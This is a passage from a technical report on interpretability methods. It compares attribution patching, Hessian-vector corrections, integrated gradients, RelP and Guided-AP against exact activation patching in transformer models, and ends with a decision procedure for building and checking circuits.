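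A single second-order step can also make a good estimate much worse. If we take the gradient on the other prompt in the attention example, the gap rises from −2 to 8, and the linear estimate is 1.05 for a true change of 0.880. The curve bends upward at −2, and the quadratic term extends that curvature over the whole patch, which adds 4.00 and raises the estimate to 5.05.

### Several smaller steps

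Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and computes a new gradient and a new Hessian-vector product at the start of each part:

Δ̂_K = Σₖ [∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], where aₖ = a + (k/K)δ and k runs from 0 to K − 1

With five steps, the attention example works out as follows.

| Change in gap | Gradient term | Quadratic term | Estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
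| 8 → 6 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| 6 → 4 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.016 |
| 4 → 2 | −0.035 | −0.034 | −0.069 | −0.101 |
| 2 → 0 | −0.210 | −0.160 | −0.370 | −0.381 |
| 0 → −2 | −0.500 | 0.000 | −0.500 | −0.381 |
| Total | −0.751 | −0.200 | −0.950 | −0.880 |

The total is about 8% too large. Most of the error comes from the last step, which starts at the steepest point of the curve. The second derivative is zero there, so the correction does not account for the flattening that follows.

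After a single step, the remaining error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the patch. Splitting the patch into K equal steps makes this bound K³ times smaller for each step, so the bound on the total error over K steps is L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). Five steps therefore make the bound 25 times smaller. The error itself can fall less evenly. In the example, one, two, three, five and ten steps give −0.020, −0.743, −1.169, −0.950 and −0.895.

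### Corrections that share a backward pass

An appendix to Zhang and Wang's paper describes correcting all components at once by computing one Hessian-vector product for all the patches together and giving each component its part of the result. But each part includes second derivatives between that component and all the others, which have no effect when only one component changes.

In the earlier example, where a query and a key both rise from 1 to 3, attribution patching correctly gives each an effect of 2 on their product. A shared Hessian-vector product would raise each estimate to 4.

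Zhang and colleagues measured these cross terms for attention heads in Qwen3-8B on IOI. For each head, they divided the square root of the sum of the squared cross terms by the head's own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 in a set of 32 heads and 77 among all 1,152. Giving each patch a random sign makes the cross terms average out over many products, but with ratios this large, the result is very noisy when only a few products are used.

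It is unclear how far this affects Zhang and Wang's results. They count ten backward passes per component for the five-step correction, the same as for IG with ten points. They estimate that IG would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B and call this infeasible, yet they report five-step results for that model. Sharing products between heads could explain how they ran the correction there. In the smaller models, the five-step correction and per-head IG mostly have similar errors, which would be surprising if large cross terms had distorted one of them. Zhang and Wang state that their circuit tests used exact scores for isolated edges.

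### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term to predict which estimates are wrong. Their reliability score is the size of that term relative to the attribution patching estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A higher score means a less reliable estimate. When higher-order terms are small compared with the quadratic term, R approximates the linearization error as a fraction of the estimate. For long patches, R can be far too high or too low, as these examples with a single softmax show.

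| Change in gap | Linear estimate | True change | Reliability score | Size of error ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1.5 | −0.052 | −0.063 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 8 → −2 | −0.003 | −0.880 | 5.0 | 260 |
| −2 → 8 | 1.050 | 0.880 | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| 0 → −10 | −2.500 | −0.500 | 0.0 | 0.80 |

The score flags the saturated weight (8 → −2), even though one second-order step can't repair it. It also flags the estimate for −2 → 8, which is fairly good, and misses the estimate for 0 → −10, which is five times too large.

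Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as a failure if its relative error exceeded 50%. The AUC was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen failure had a higher score than a randomly chosen success 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 89% of the failures, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components were failures.

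These figures imply that about 16% of the estimates failed and that the threshold flagged about 31% of the successes. If the scores on each side of the threshold were in random order, the AUC would be 0.79. The AUC is only 0.70, so the failures among the flagged components must tend to have lower scores than the false alarms. A score above 0.3 is therefore a useful warning, but a score of 4 is not necessarily a stronger warning than a score of 1.

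Zhang and Wang report a much higher AUC after dividing components into quarters by the length of the patch or the size of the true effect. It is above 0.97 in every quarter except the lowest, for every model they tested. The two results are compatible if most failures are in the lowest quarter, where a tiny true effect makes a relative error above 50% easy to reach. For example, suppose four fifths of the failures are there and outrank a success only 63% of the time, while the rest outrank one 97% of the time. The overall AUC would then be 0.70. Failures in components with tiny effects rarely matter, so 0.97 may better describe the score's performance on important components. However, researchers can exclude the lowest quarter in advance only if they divide components by patch length, because measuring the true effect requires activation patching.

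The score is less useful for saving computation, because it already contains δᵀHδ, the only quantity that the one-step correction needs. Anyone who has computed the score exactly can correct every component with no significant extra computation. Zhang and Wang propose computing the score for all components and correcting only those above a threshold, and they report 91% of the full improvement with 26% of the computation for GPT-2 on IOI. It makes more sense to use the score to choose which components get several steps or an exact patch.

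### Accuracy by model and task

Zhang and Wang's main results are top-5 relative errors for attention heads. All the models are from before 2025, and the largest has 9 billion parameters.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | IG, ten points | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IOI (name swap)** | | | | | |
| GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 10.2% |
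| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 22.2% |
| **Greater-Than** | | | | | |
| GPT-2 | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 37.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | – | – |
| **Factual completion** | | | | | |
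| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% | 35.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – | – |
| Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% | 65.9% |

On name swaps, five steps reduce the error to between 3% and 7% in four of the five models. In Pythia-410M, a single step makes the error more than twice as large. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches in this model are too large for a Taylor expansion around the base point. A third-order expansion also failed. Five steps bring the error slightly below that of attribution patching, and it stops improving after about ten steps.

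They also report that one step reduces the error for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than from 7.4% to 0.6%, which they call their strongest correction. However, they say in a note to the same results that they omitted the other methods because the task requires patching a two-digit number as a single token, and Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers. This problem would also affect the one-step result, so it is safer to disregard that figure.

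### The error that remains on factual prompts

On factual completion, five steps lower the error by only 4 to 11 percentage points. IG does no better, leaving an error of 64% in Pythia-410M. This is strange because Zhang and Wang's version of IG moves one head at a time along its own patch, so it should converge to the true effect. In an appendix, they call this version exact and treat it as the limit of achievable accuracy. They do not explain the 64% error anywhere in the paper.

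On name swaps in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. This counts against the possibility that ten points are too few because the metric changes within a short stretch of the path between them.

Another possibility is that the gradients and the patched runs did not test exactly the same intervention, for instance because they changed different token positions. IG would then converge to the wrong number. This would be consistent with IG and the five-step correction being within half a percentage point of each other on all three factual tasks where Zhang and Wang ran both. But any mismatch would have to affect mainly the most important heads, because the median error for heads in Pythia-410M was only 4.1% before correction and 1.1% after it.

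Factual recall does not seem to be the obstacle. In a separate test, Zhang and Wang changed the subject of factual prompts, for example from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum, instead of inserting a random token. One step lowered the mean absolute error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. This is a different error measure, so the improvement could still be small for the top five heads.

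An interpolation sweep on those five heads would help find the cause. If the metric at the end of the sweep differs from the activation patching result, the interventions differ. If it matches but the gradients don't add up to it, there are too few points or the gradients are wrong. Until someone does this, we can't attribute attribution patching's errors of 42–69% on factual prompts entirely to linearization.

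### Comparison with integrated gradients

Zhang and Wang treat a five-step correction as using the same compute as IG with ten points, since each step takes two backward passes. With compute matched this way, they found no significant difference between the two methods on seven of nine tasks. The correction was significantly better on IOI in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but by less than half a percentage point. The gap of almost ten percentage points for GPT-2 on Greater-Than was not significant (p = 0.18).

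On IOI in Pythia-410M, IG with ten points had a lower error than both the five-step correction and IG with 35 points. They also highlight that the five-step correction had a lower error than IG with 35 points while using less than a third of the compute, but this mostly reflects the unexplained rise in IG's error as they added points.

In theory, IG should need less computation than the K-step correction if its points are well placed. With S gradients taken at the midpoints of equal intervals, its error bound is L₃‖δ‖³/(24S²). For the same computation as the K-step correction, S is 2K, which makes this bound 16 times smaller than the correction's. In the attention example, ten midpoint gradients give −0.884, while the five-step correction gives −0.950. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces the points unevenly and gives them different weights, gives −0.871 with four gradients.

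Zhang and colleagues used Gauss–Legendre points when they compared the methods again on Gemma-2-9B. In each layer they tested, they corrected 256 of the 14,336 neurons and kept the attribution patching estimates for the rest. Each error below is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect.

| Method | IOI | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
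| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| One-step correction | 1.32% | 1.76% | 1.03% | 19 |
| Five-step correction | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.93% | 169–170 |
| IG, four points | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.92% | 73–74 |

IG reached the same accuracy as the five-step correction in less than half the time. Doubling the number of IG points to eight did not change IG's errors, so the path averages had converged, and most of the remaining error presumably comes from the uncorrected neurons. A single step gave most of the improvement, especially on IOI and factual completion. All three corrections took much longer per neuron than exact patching.

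### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee published Integrated Hessians in 2021 to measure how features interact. The method averages second derivatives along a path instead of taking them at one end, and Zhang and Wang tested it as a correction to attribution patching. It weights each second derivative by the product of two fractions, each ranging from 0 to 1. Each fraction averages one half, so if the curvature is constant, δᵀHδ gets a weight of one quarter. The Taylor expansion requires one half, so the correction is half as large as it should be.

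For the curve m(t) = 2t − t², the linear estimate is 2 and the true change is 1. The HVP correction subtracts 1 and gives the exact answer. Integrated Hessians subtracts 0.5 and gives 1.5. Averaging the gradient over the same path points, instead of taking it at the base point, would subtract the remaining 0.5.

The five-step correction had a lower error than Integrated Hessians on all nine tasks where Zhang and Wang compared them, but the one-step correction sometimes had a higher one. On IOI, the one-step error was 12.0% in GPT-2, against 10.2% for Integrated Hessians, and 47.5% in Pythia-410M, against 22.2%. Half a correction adds less error when the full quadratic term overshoots, and averaging along the path makes the result depend less on the curvature at the base point.

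### Recovered heads and circuits

More accurate scores can change which heads a researcher includes in a circuit. For GPT-2 on IOI, one second-order step raised the number of true top-ten heads in the estimated top ten from eight to nine, and the number of true top-20 heads in the estimated top 20 from 19 to 20. The head still missing from the top ten is head 11 in layer 4, which ranks 7th by activation patching and moved from 27th to 12th in the estimated ranking. Its estimate rose from 0.174 to 0.404, about half its true effect of 0.765. The reliability score flagged this head at 1.32, but the actual error was 3.4 times the original estimate.

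On Greater-Than, the best method differed between models:

| Share of true top heads recovered | GPT-2, top 5 | GPT-2, top 20 | Pythia-410M, top 5 | Pythia-410M, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 70.1% | 49.1% | 76.0% | 49.8% |
| One step | 72.5% | 49.1% | 80.4% | 51.0% |
| Five steps | 83.2% | 53.8% | 79.6% | 51.3% |
| IG, ten points | 73.0% | 49.4% | 80.0% | 51.0% |

One step hardly changed the overall order of the heads. Kendall's τ changed by at most 0.015 on any task where Zhang and Wang report both values. In Pythia-410M on IOI, the step made the top of the ranking worse. NDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, fell from 1.00 to 0.70 for the top five heads.

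Zhang and Wang also built circuits from second-order edge scores and tested them on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its measures is how well a circuit recovers the model's performance, and the other is how far the circuit deviates from that performance in either direction. Five-step scores did better than EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on IOI, where EAP-IG had the best recovery (3.29, against 2.15 for five steps) and plain EAP had the smallest deviation.

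## Choosing a method and checking the resulting circuit

Activation patching gives the exact effect of one component in one forward pass, so whether any of the corrections above is worth running depends on how many components it can score with the same passes. It also depends on how the scores will be used, because the most accurate scores do not always give the most faithful circuit.

### Passes per prompt

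Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 in total. Scoring all of them on one prompt takes the following passes, not counting the runs that collect the activations.

| Method | Passes for all 1,024 heads |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 backward |
| EAP-IG, five points | 5 forward and 5 backward |
| GradDrop | 32 backward, on top of attribution patching |
| Activation patching | 1,024 forward |
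| One-step HVP correction, each head separately | 2,048 backward |
| Five-step HVP correction, each head separately | 10,240 backward |
| IG with ten points, each head separately | 10,240 backward |

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so correcting a single head with one second-order step takes at least four times as much as patching it. All heads could share the first backward pass, which would reduce the number of backward passes from 2,048 to 1,025, but each one still takes more computation than a forward pass. Activation patching can also skip the layers before the patch, where nothing changes, and run many patches in one batch.

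Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 exact patches on Qwen3-8B in 14 seconds and 400 Hessian-vector products in 52 seconds, so one product took as long as about 15 patches. Some of this gap comes from batching, since they ran the patches 16 at a time and the products one at a time. At these rates, patching all 1,152 heads takes about ten seconds per prompt, while computing one product per head takes two and a half minutes.

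The gap was just as clear for neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, exact patches on all 14,336 neurons in a layer took 53–125 seconds, depending on the task, less time than the five-step correction took for 256 of them.

For the isolated effect of one component, a separate correction is therefore almost never better than an exact measurement. Derivatives save computation when one calculation can be reused. The gradient from a single backward pass can be used for every component and, if the base prompt is fixed, for every contrasting prompt. A Hessian-vector product contains the second-order interactions between one patched head and all the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 products would cover all 523,776 pairs of heads, while activation patching would need a separate run for each pair. At 15 patches per product, the products would take as long as about 15,000 patches, but they would miss any higher-order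 interactions.

### The claim that integrated gradients is infeasible at 8 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang ran the five-step correction on Llama-3.1-8B but called ten-point IG infeasible, mainly because they counted passes differently for the two methods. In their implementation appendix, they count IG passes one head at a time but describe the HVP correction as a calculation for all heads at once, with two backward passes per prompt.

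The times measured for smaller models are consistent with the shared calculation. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching took 0.8 seconds per prompt for all components, or 2.2 seconds with the correction. With shared products, five steps would take ten backward passes for the whole model instead of 10,240. IG with ten points also takes ten backward passes if all the heads move along their paths together. Both shared versions mix interactions between heads into the scores, so neither estimates what activation patching measures.

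The times for the larger models are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang give 2.4–28.7 GPU-hours per task for the one-step correction. If they had corrected each head separately, ten-point IG would have needed five times as many backward passes, which would take about 12–144 GPU-hours. That is at most six days, well short of the 25 days they estimate.

Exact patching was feasible for this model, because Zhang and Wang must have run activation patching on all the heads to find the five most important ones and the range of the true effects.

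A similar mismatch affects their circuit results. They report that one-step scores for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 took 5.8 seconds on 100 examples. That time cannot apply to the circuits they tested, because those used a separate calculation for each edge, which would mean more than three million products on 100 examples.

### RelP

RelP (relevance patching) changes the backward pass to improve all the estimates at once. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, built it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that starts from a network's output and divides it among the components of each earlier layer. A component's share, its relevance, is its activation times a coefficient ρ. The rules for computing ρ aim to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer. RelP puts this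 coefficient in place of the gradient:

Δ̂ = ρ · δ

Each type of step in the transformer has its own rule.

| Step | Rule | What it does in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | LN-rule | Holds the normalization scale constant |
| GELU or Swish | Identity rule | Treats the function as its input times a constant factor |
| Attention | AH-rule | Holds the attention weights constant |
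| Product of two branches in a gated MLP | Half-rule | Halves the gradient |
| Matrix multiplication | 0-rule, ε-rule or γ-rule | Keeps the ordinary gradient (0), reduces noise (ε) or favours positive contributions (γ) |

With the 0-rule, RelP is the frozen linearization from the start of this report, except that it halves the gradient at products. It uses the slope of the frozen line where attribution patching uses the slope of the tangent.

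RelP's rules conserve the total of ρ · a, which divides up the output on the base prompt, but RelP estimates a patch's effect by multiplying ρ by the difference in activations between two prompts. Conserving total relevance therefore doesn't make the estimate accurate. For example, if the input to Swish rises from 1 to 3, its output rises by 2.13. The frozen line that RelP uses predicts a rise of 1.46 and the tangent predicts 1.86, so RelP would be less accurate on that step. Its advantage must come from patches where the frozen line is more accurate, such as replacing a whole residual stream with another of similar length just before the final normalization.

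Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts with swapped names. They patched residual streams, attention outputs and MLP outputs in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. RelP's scores correlated better with the effects measured by activation patching across these models, especially for residual streams and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

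A single large error can make a correlation very low even when the other estimates are accurate, so a correlation of 0.006 does not mean that every estimate was useless. Suppose five layers have true effects of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, and the estimates are exact except that the last is 0.25. The correlation is then only 0.14. The first MLP layer could have lowered the correlation in this way in GPT-2 Large, since Nanda found it poorly estimated in GPT-2 Small. Correlation also ignores a common scaling factor, so 0.956 does not mean that RelP got the sizes right.

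The half-rule cannot explain the GPT-2 result because GPT-2 has no gated MLPs. In models with gated MLPs, the rule halves the strength of paths through the MLPs but not of the skip connections, so it changes the relative strength of paths as well as the overall scale.

Another limitation of RelP is that it holds attention weights constant, so it gives every query and key a score of zero. It therefore can't be used to find the heads that determine where the model attends. The limitation may matter little for patches to whole residual streams, which Tanyel and Ayvaz found kept 90% of their summed effect with attention frozen.

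MLP outputs, where RelP improved the most, are few enough to patch exactly. GPT-2 Large has 36 MLP layers, so patching each one at every position of a short prompt takes a few hundred forward passes. RelP saves more computation on neurons. Arora and colleagues used it to find circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that almost fully accounted for subject–verb agreement. These circuits were better than those from IG, but the two methods did about equally well when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used them to find circuits of learned features in Pythia-70M.

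### Spending a budget of exact patches

When there are too many components to patch each one exactly, the simplest approach is to patch only those with the highest attribution patching scores. Kramár and colleagues call this verification. It can still miss an important component whose score is near zero.

Patching a random sample of the remaining components gives only a weak guarantee about such misses. If 300 randomly chosen neurons all have small effects, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the rest have large ones, which could still be about 140 neurons in a layer of 14,000.

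Kramár and colleagues instead patch random subsets of the remaining components, which tests every component many times. In a simple version, each run patches a random half of these components. For each component, we take the average metric over the runs that patched it and subtract the average over the runs that did not. If the effects are roughly additive, the difference estimates that component's effect, with a standard error of 2σ/√m, where σ is the spread of the metric across runs and m is the number of runs.

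For example, if σ is 0.1, 400 runs give a standard error of 0.01. A 95% bound that holds for 1,000 components at once is about four standard errors wide, so any component with an estimate near zero would have a true effect of at most about 0.04. Establishing this would take 400 runs instead of 1,000. With 10,000 components and the same σ, the bound would widen only to about 0.046.

Components with large effects should be found first and left out of the subsets, because a component with an effect of 1 that appears in half of the runs would raise σ to about 0.5 and make every bound five times wider. The bound may also not hold for a component's isolated effect, because each component is tested alongside many other patched components and the result can differ if they interact.

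Zhang and colleagues use exact measurements to correct the components they don't measure. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the fact that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. With a budget of 256 patches per layer, it works as follows:

1. Sort the neurons by the size of their attribution patching score and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch 64 neurons, eight from each group, and compute each one's linearization error.
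3. Add the median of these errors to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest scores.

Using the median keeps outliers from distorting the correction. If five measured errors are 0.010, 0.012, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.900, the median is 0.015 but the mean is 0.19, which would be far too large a correction for most neurons. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues computed the median from the 256 highest-scoring neurons, the correction increased the error in eight of nine model-task combinations.

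Compared with spending the same time on verification alone, Guided-AP reduced the mean absolute error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. The reductions were 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B. The errors were already small without Guided-AP. On a subset of the IOI prompts in Gemma, the total error was 1.47% of the total effect for plain attribution patching, 1.29% with verification and 0.95% with Guided-AP.

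Whether this is worth doing depends on the accuracy required. Verification alone needed 2,416 patches per layer and 16 seconds to bring the error on the full set of IOI prompts below 1%, while Guided-AP took 2 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, verifying 32 neurons was enough and took less time than Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP did not reach 1% error.

Guided-AP is also unlikely to find a component that attribution patching missed. It adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, which doesn't change their order from most negative to most positive. Guided-AP and verification alone both found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma.

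A second version of Guided-AP corrects average effects over many prompts. It works because the estimate for a given head tends to have similar errors on different prompts of a task. Zhang and colleagues took 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of prompts, averaged the errors for each measured head, and added that average to the head's mean estimate on 100 new groups. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the average effects by 79% in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Qwen3-8B, even though only 13–18% of the heads had been measured and no exact patches were run on the new prompts.

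On IOI, the same correction increased the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 halves its size, but one of 0.25 makes it larger. Zhang and colleagues had measured heads on prompts where the heads' estimates were among the largest, and errors on those prompts may not be typical. They found no clear benefit on subject–verb agreement. Where the correction did help, they project that it would take 500–2,700 prompts to offset the work of the initial measurements, so in a shorter analysis that work is better spent on verification.

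### From accurate scores to a faithful circuit

All of these methods improve estimates for one component at a time, but a circuit's faithfulness also depends on interactions between components. The standard test is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025). One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits.

MIB builds circuits of several sizes from a method's scores, measures the faithfulness of each, and summarizes the curve of faithfulness against circuit size in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the full model's faithfulness of 1, and lower is better.

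CPR and CMD can disagree. If faithfulness is 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 over three equal ranges of circuit size, the CPR is 1.0, which looks perfect, but the CMD is 0.33. A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. *MIB*'s organizers used both measures again in a 2025 competition, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find components that help the model perform well and CMD to explain everything the model does on the task. Researchers usually choose edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so the two measures are often computed on different circuits.

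Zhang and Wang's results on IOI allow a rough test of whether more accurate scores give better circuits. The table lists their errors for the top five heads next to their MIB results for circuits made of edges.

| Model and method | Top-5 error for heads | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first-order | 18.1% | 1.19 | 0.0352 |
| GPT-2, one step | 12.0% | 2.11 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-2, five steps | 3.0% | 2.24 | 0.0253 |
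| Gemma-2-2B, first-order | 16.5% | 1.28 | 0.0445 |
| Gemma-2-2B, one step | 9.1% | 1.35 | 0.0509 |
| Gemma-2-2B, five steps | 6.6% | 2.15 | 0.0544 |

In GPT-2, the corrections improved both the scores and the circuits. In Gemma-2-2B, the head scores became more accurate at each step while the CMD became worse. The comparison is imperfect because heads and edges are different components, and Gemma-2-2B on IOI was the one exception among Zhang and Wang's six settings. Still, neither accurate scores for single components nor a high CPR guarantees a faithful circuit. EAP-IG's CPR of 3.29 for Gemma-2-2B on IOI means its circuits preferred the right answer on average more than three times as strongly as the full model did.

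Less accurate scores can also give good circuits, as Edin and colleagues found with GIM on the MIB benchmark. Arora and colleagues later reported that RelP did best on MIB among the attribution methods they compared.

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank components without estimating the effect of any patch. They average the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights over several paraphrases of each prompt. For each layer's attention heads, and separately for its MLP, they use a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of these gradients across prompts. A component ranks highly if it has a large share of those directions relative to its size and the gradients in its block point the same way on different prompts.

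On 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, this ranking did about as well as EAP and related methods, or better, so a ranking can be useful without accurate patching estimates. But the test was easier than MIB's in one respect, because the method ranks only 168 units in GPT-2 Small (144 heads and two weight matrices per MLP). The test also corrupted the top-ranked units, the reverse of MIB's approach, and recorded how quickly performance changed. This shows that those units matter, but not that they can do the task on their own.

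A good check of a circuit measures both faithfulness and completeness, as Arora and colleagues do. Completeness is the share of the model's performance that remains when they ablate the circuit and keep everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, and the circuit contains only one of them. Its faithfulness is 1, but its completeness is also 1, because the other head still produces the answer when the circuit is ablated. Arora and colleagues also choose their circuits on one set of prompts and test them on another, which guards against circuits that fit only the examples used to choose them.

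A researcher who only needs a faithful circuit can optimize for one directly instead of correcting the scores. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution and mask optimization were the best methods on MIB. Mask optimization learns which parts to keep by training on the behaviour of the whole circuit. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also learns its scores by training on MIB's tasks. It compared component rankings from different methods and found that they disagree mainly about MLPs. A model like Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 MLP layers, so a researcher can settle many of these disagreements by patching the MLP outputs exactly.

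### Decision procedure

Zhang and Wang's guide to choosing a method recommends the one-step correction for models with at least 8 billion parameters, and the five-step correction or ten-point IG for smaller ones. It does not list exact patching, which takes less computation than any of these if each component has its own correction. A procedure that includes it would start with the budget:

1. Multiply the number of components by the number of prompts and time one batch of exact patches. For 1,024 heads and 50 prompts, the total is 51,200 forward passes, or under eight minutes at the speed measured for Qwen3-8B. If this is affordable, patch everything and go to step 4.
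2. Otherwise, run attribution patching, with the query-key fix for queries and keys. Patch the MLP outputs exactly.
3. Verify the highest scores, then patch random subsets of the rest to bound the effects that may remain.
4. Build circuits of several sizes and measure their faithfulness and completeness on new prompts.

If something looks wrong along the way, the symptom usually points to a cause.

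| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score is zero | The metric has zero gradient at the base point | Use the logit difference | An interpolation sweep starts with a nonzero slope |
| A query or key scores near zero, but patching it moves a large attention weight | Saturated softmax | Query-key fix | Exact patches on the queries and keys that rise most in the ranking |
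| Scores for whole residual streams or the first MLP layer are far off | The patch is large relative to the stream | Exact patches, or RelP or a midpoint gradient if there are too many | Total error on a sample of exact patches |
| The score has the wrong sign or is far too small, and attention is not saturated | Direct and indirect effects nearly cancel | GradDrop for ranking, an exact patch for the size | Direct effect with later layers held at their base values |
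| The reliability score is above 0.3 | Strong curvature along the patch | An exact patch | An interpolation sweep, if the cause matters |
| Scores match activation patching, but the circuit is unfaithful | Interaction or redundancy | Score from both base points, or try EAP-IG, GIM or mask optimization | Joint-patch test, then CMD |
| The circuit is faithful but incomplete | Backup components outside the circuit | Ablate the circuit and score the remaining components again | Completeness falls towards 0 |
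| The circuit changes with the choice of prompts | Too few prompts | Add prompt pairs | The same components appear in resampled sets |
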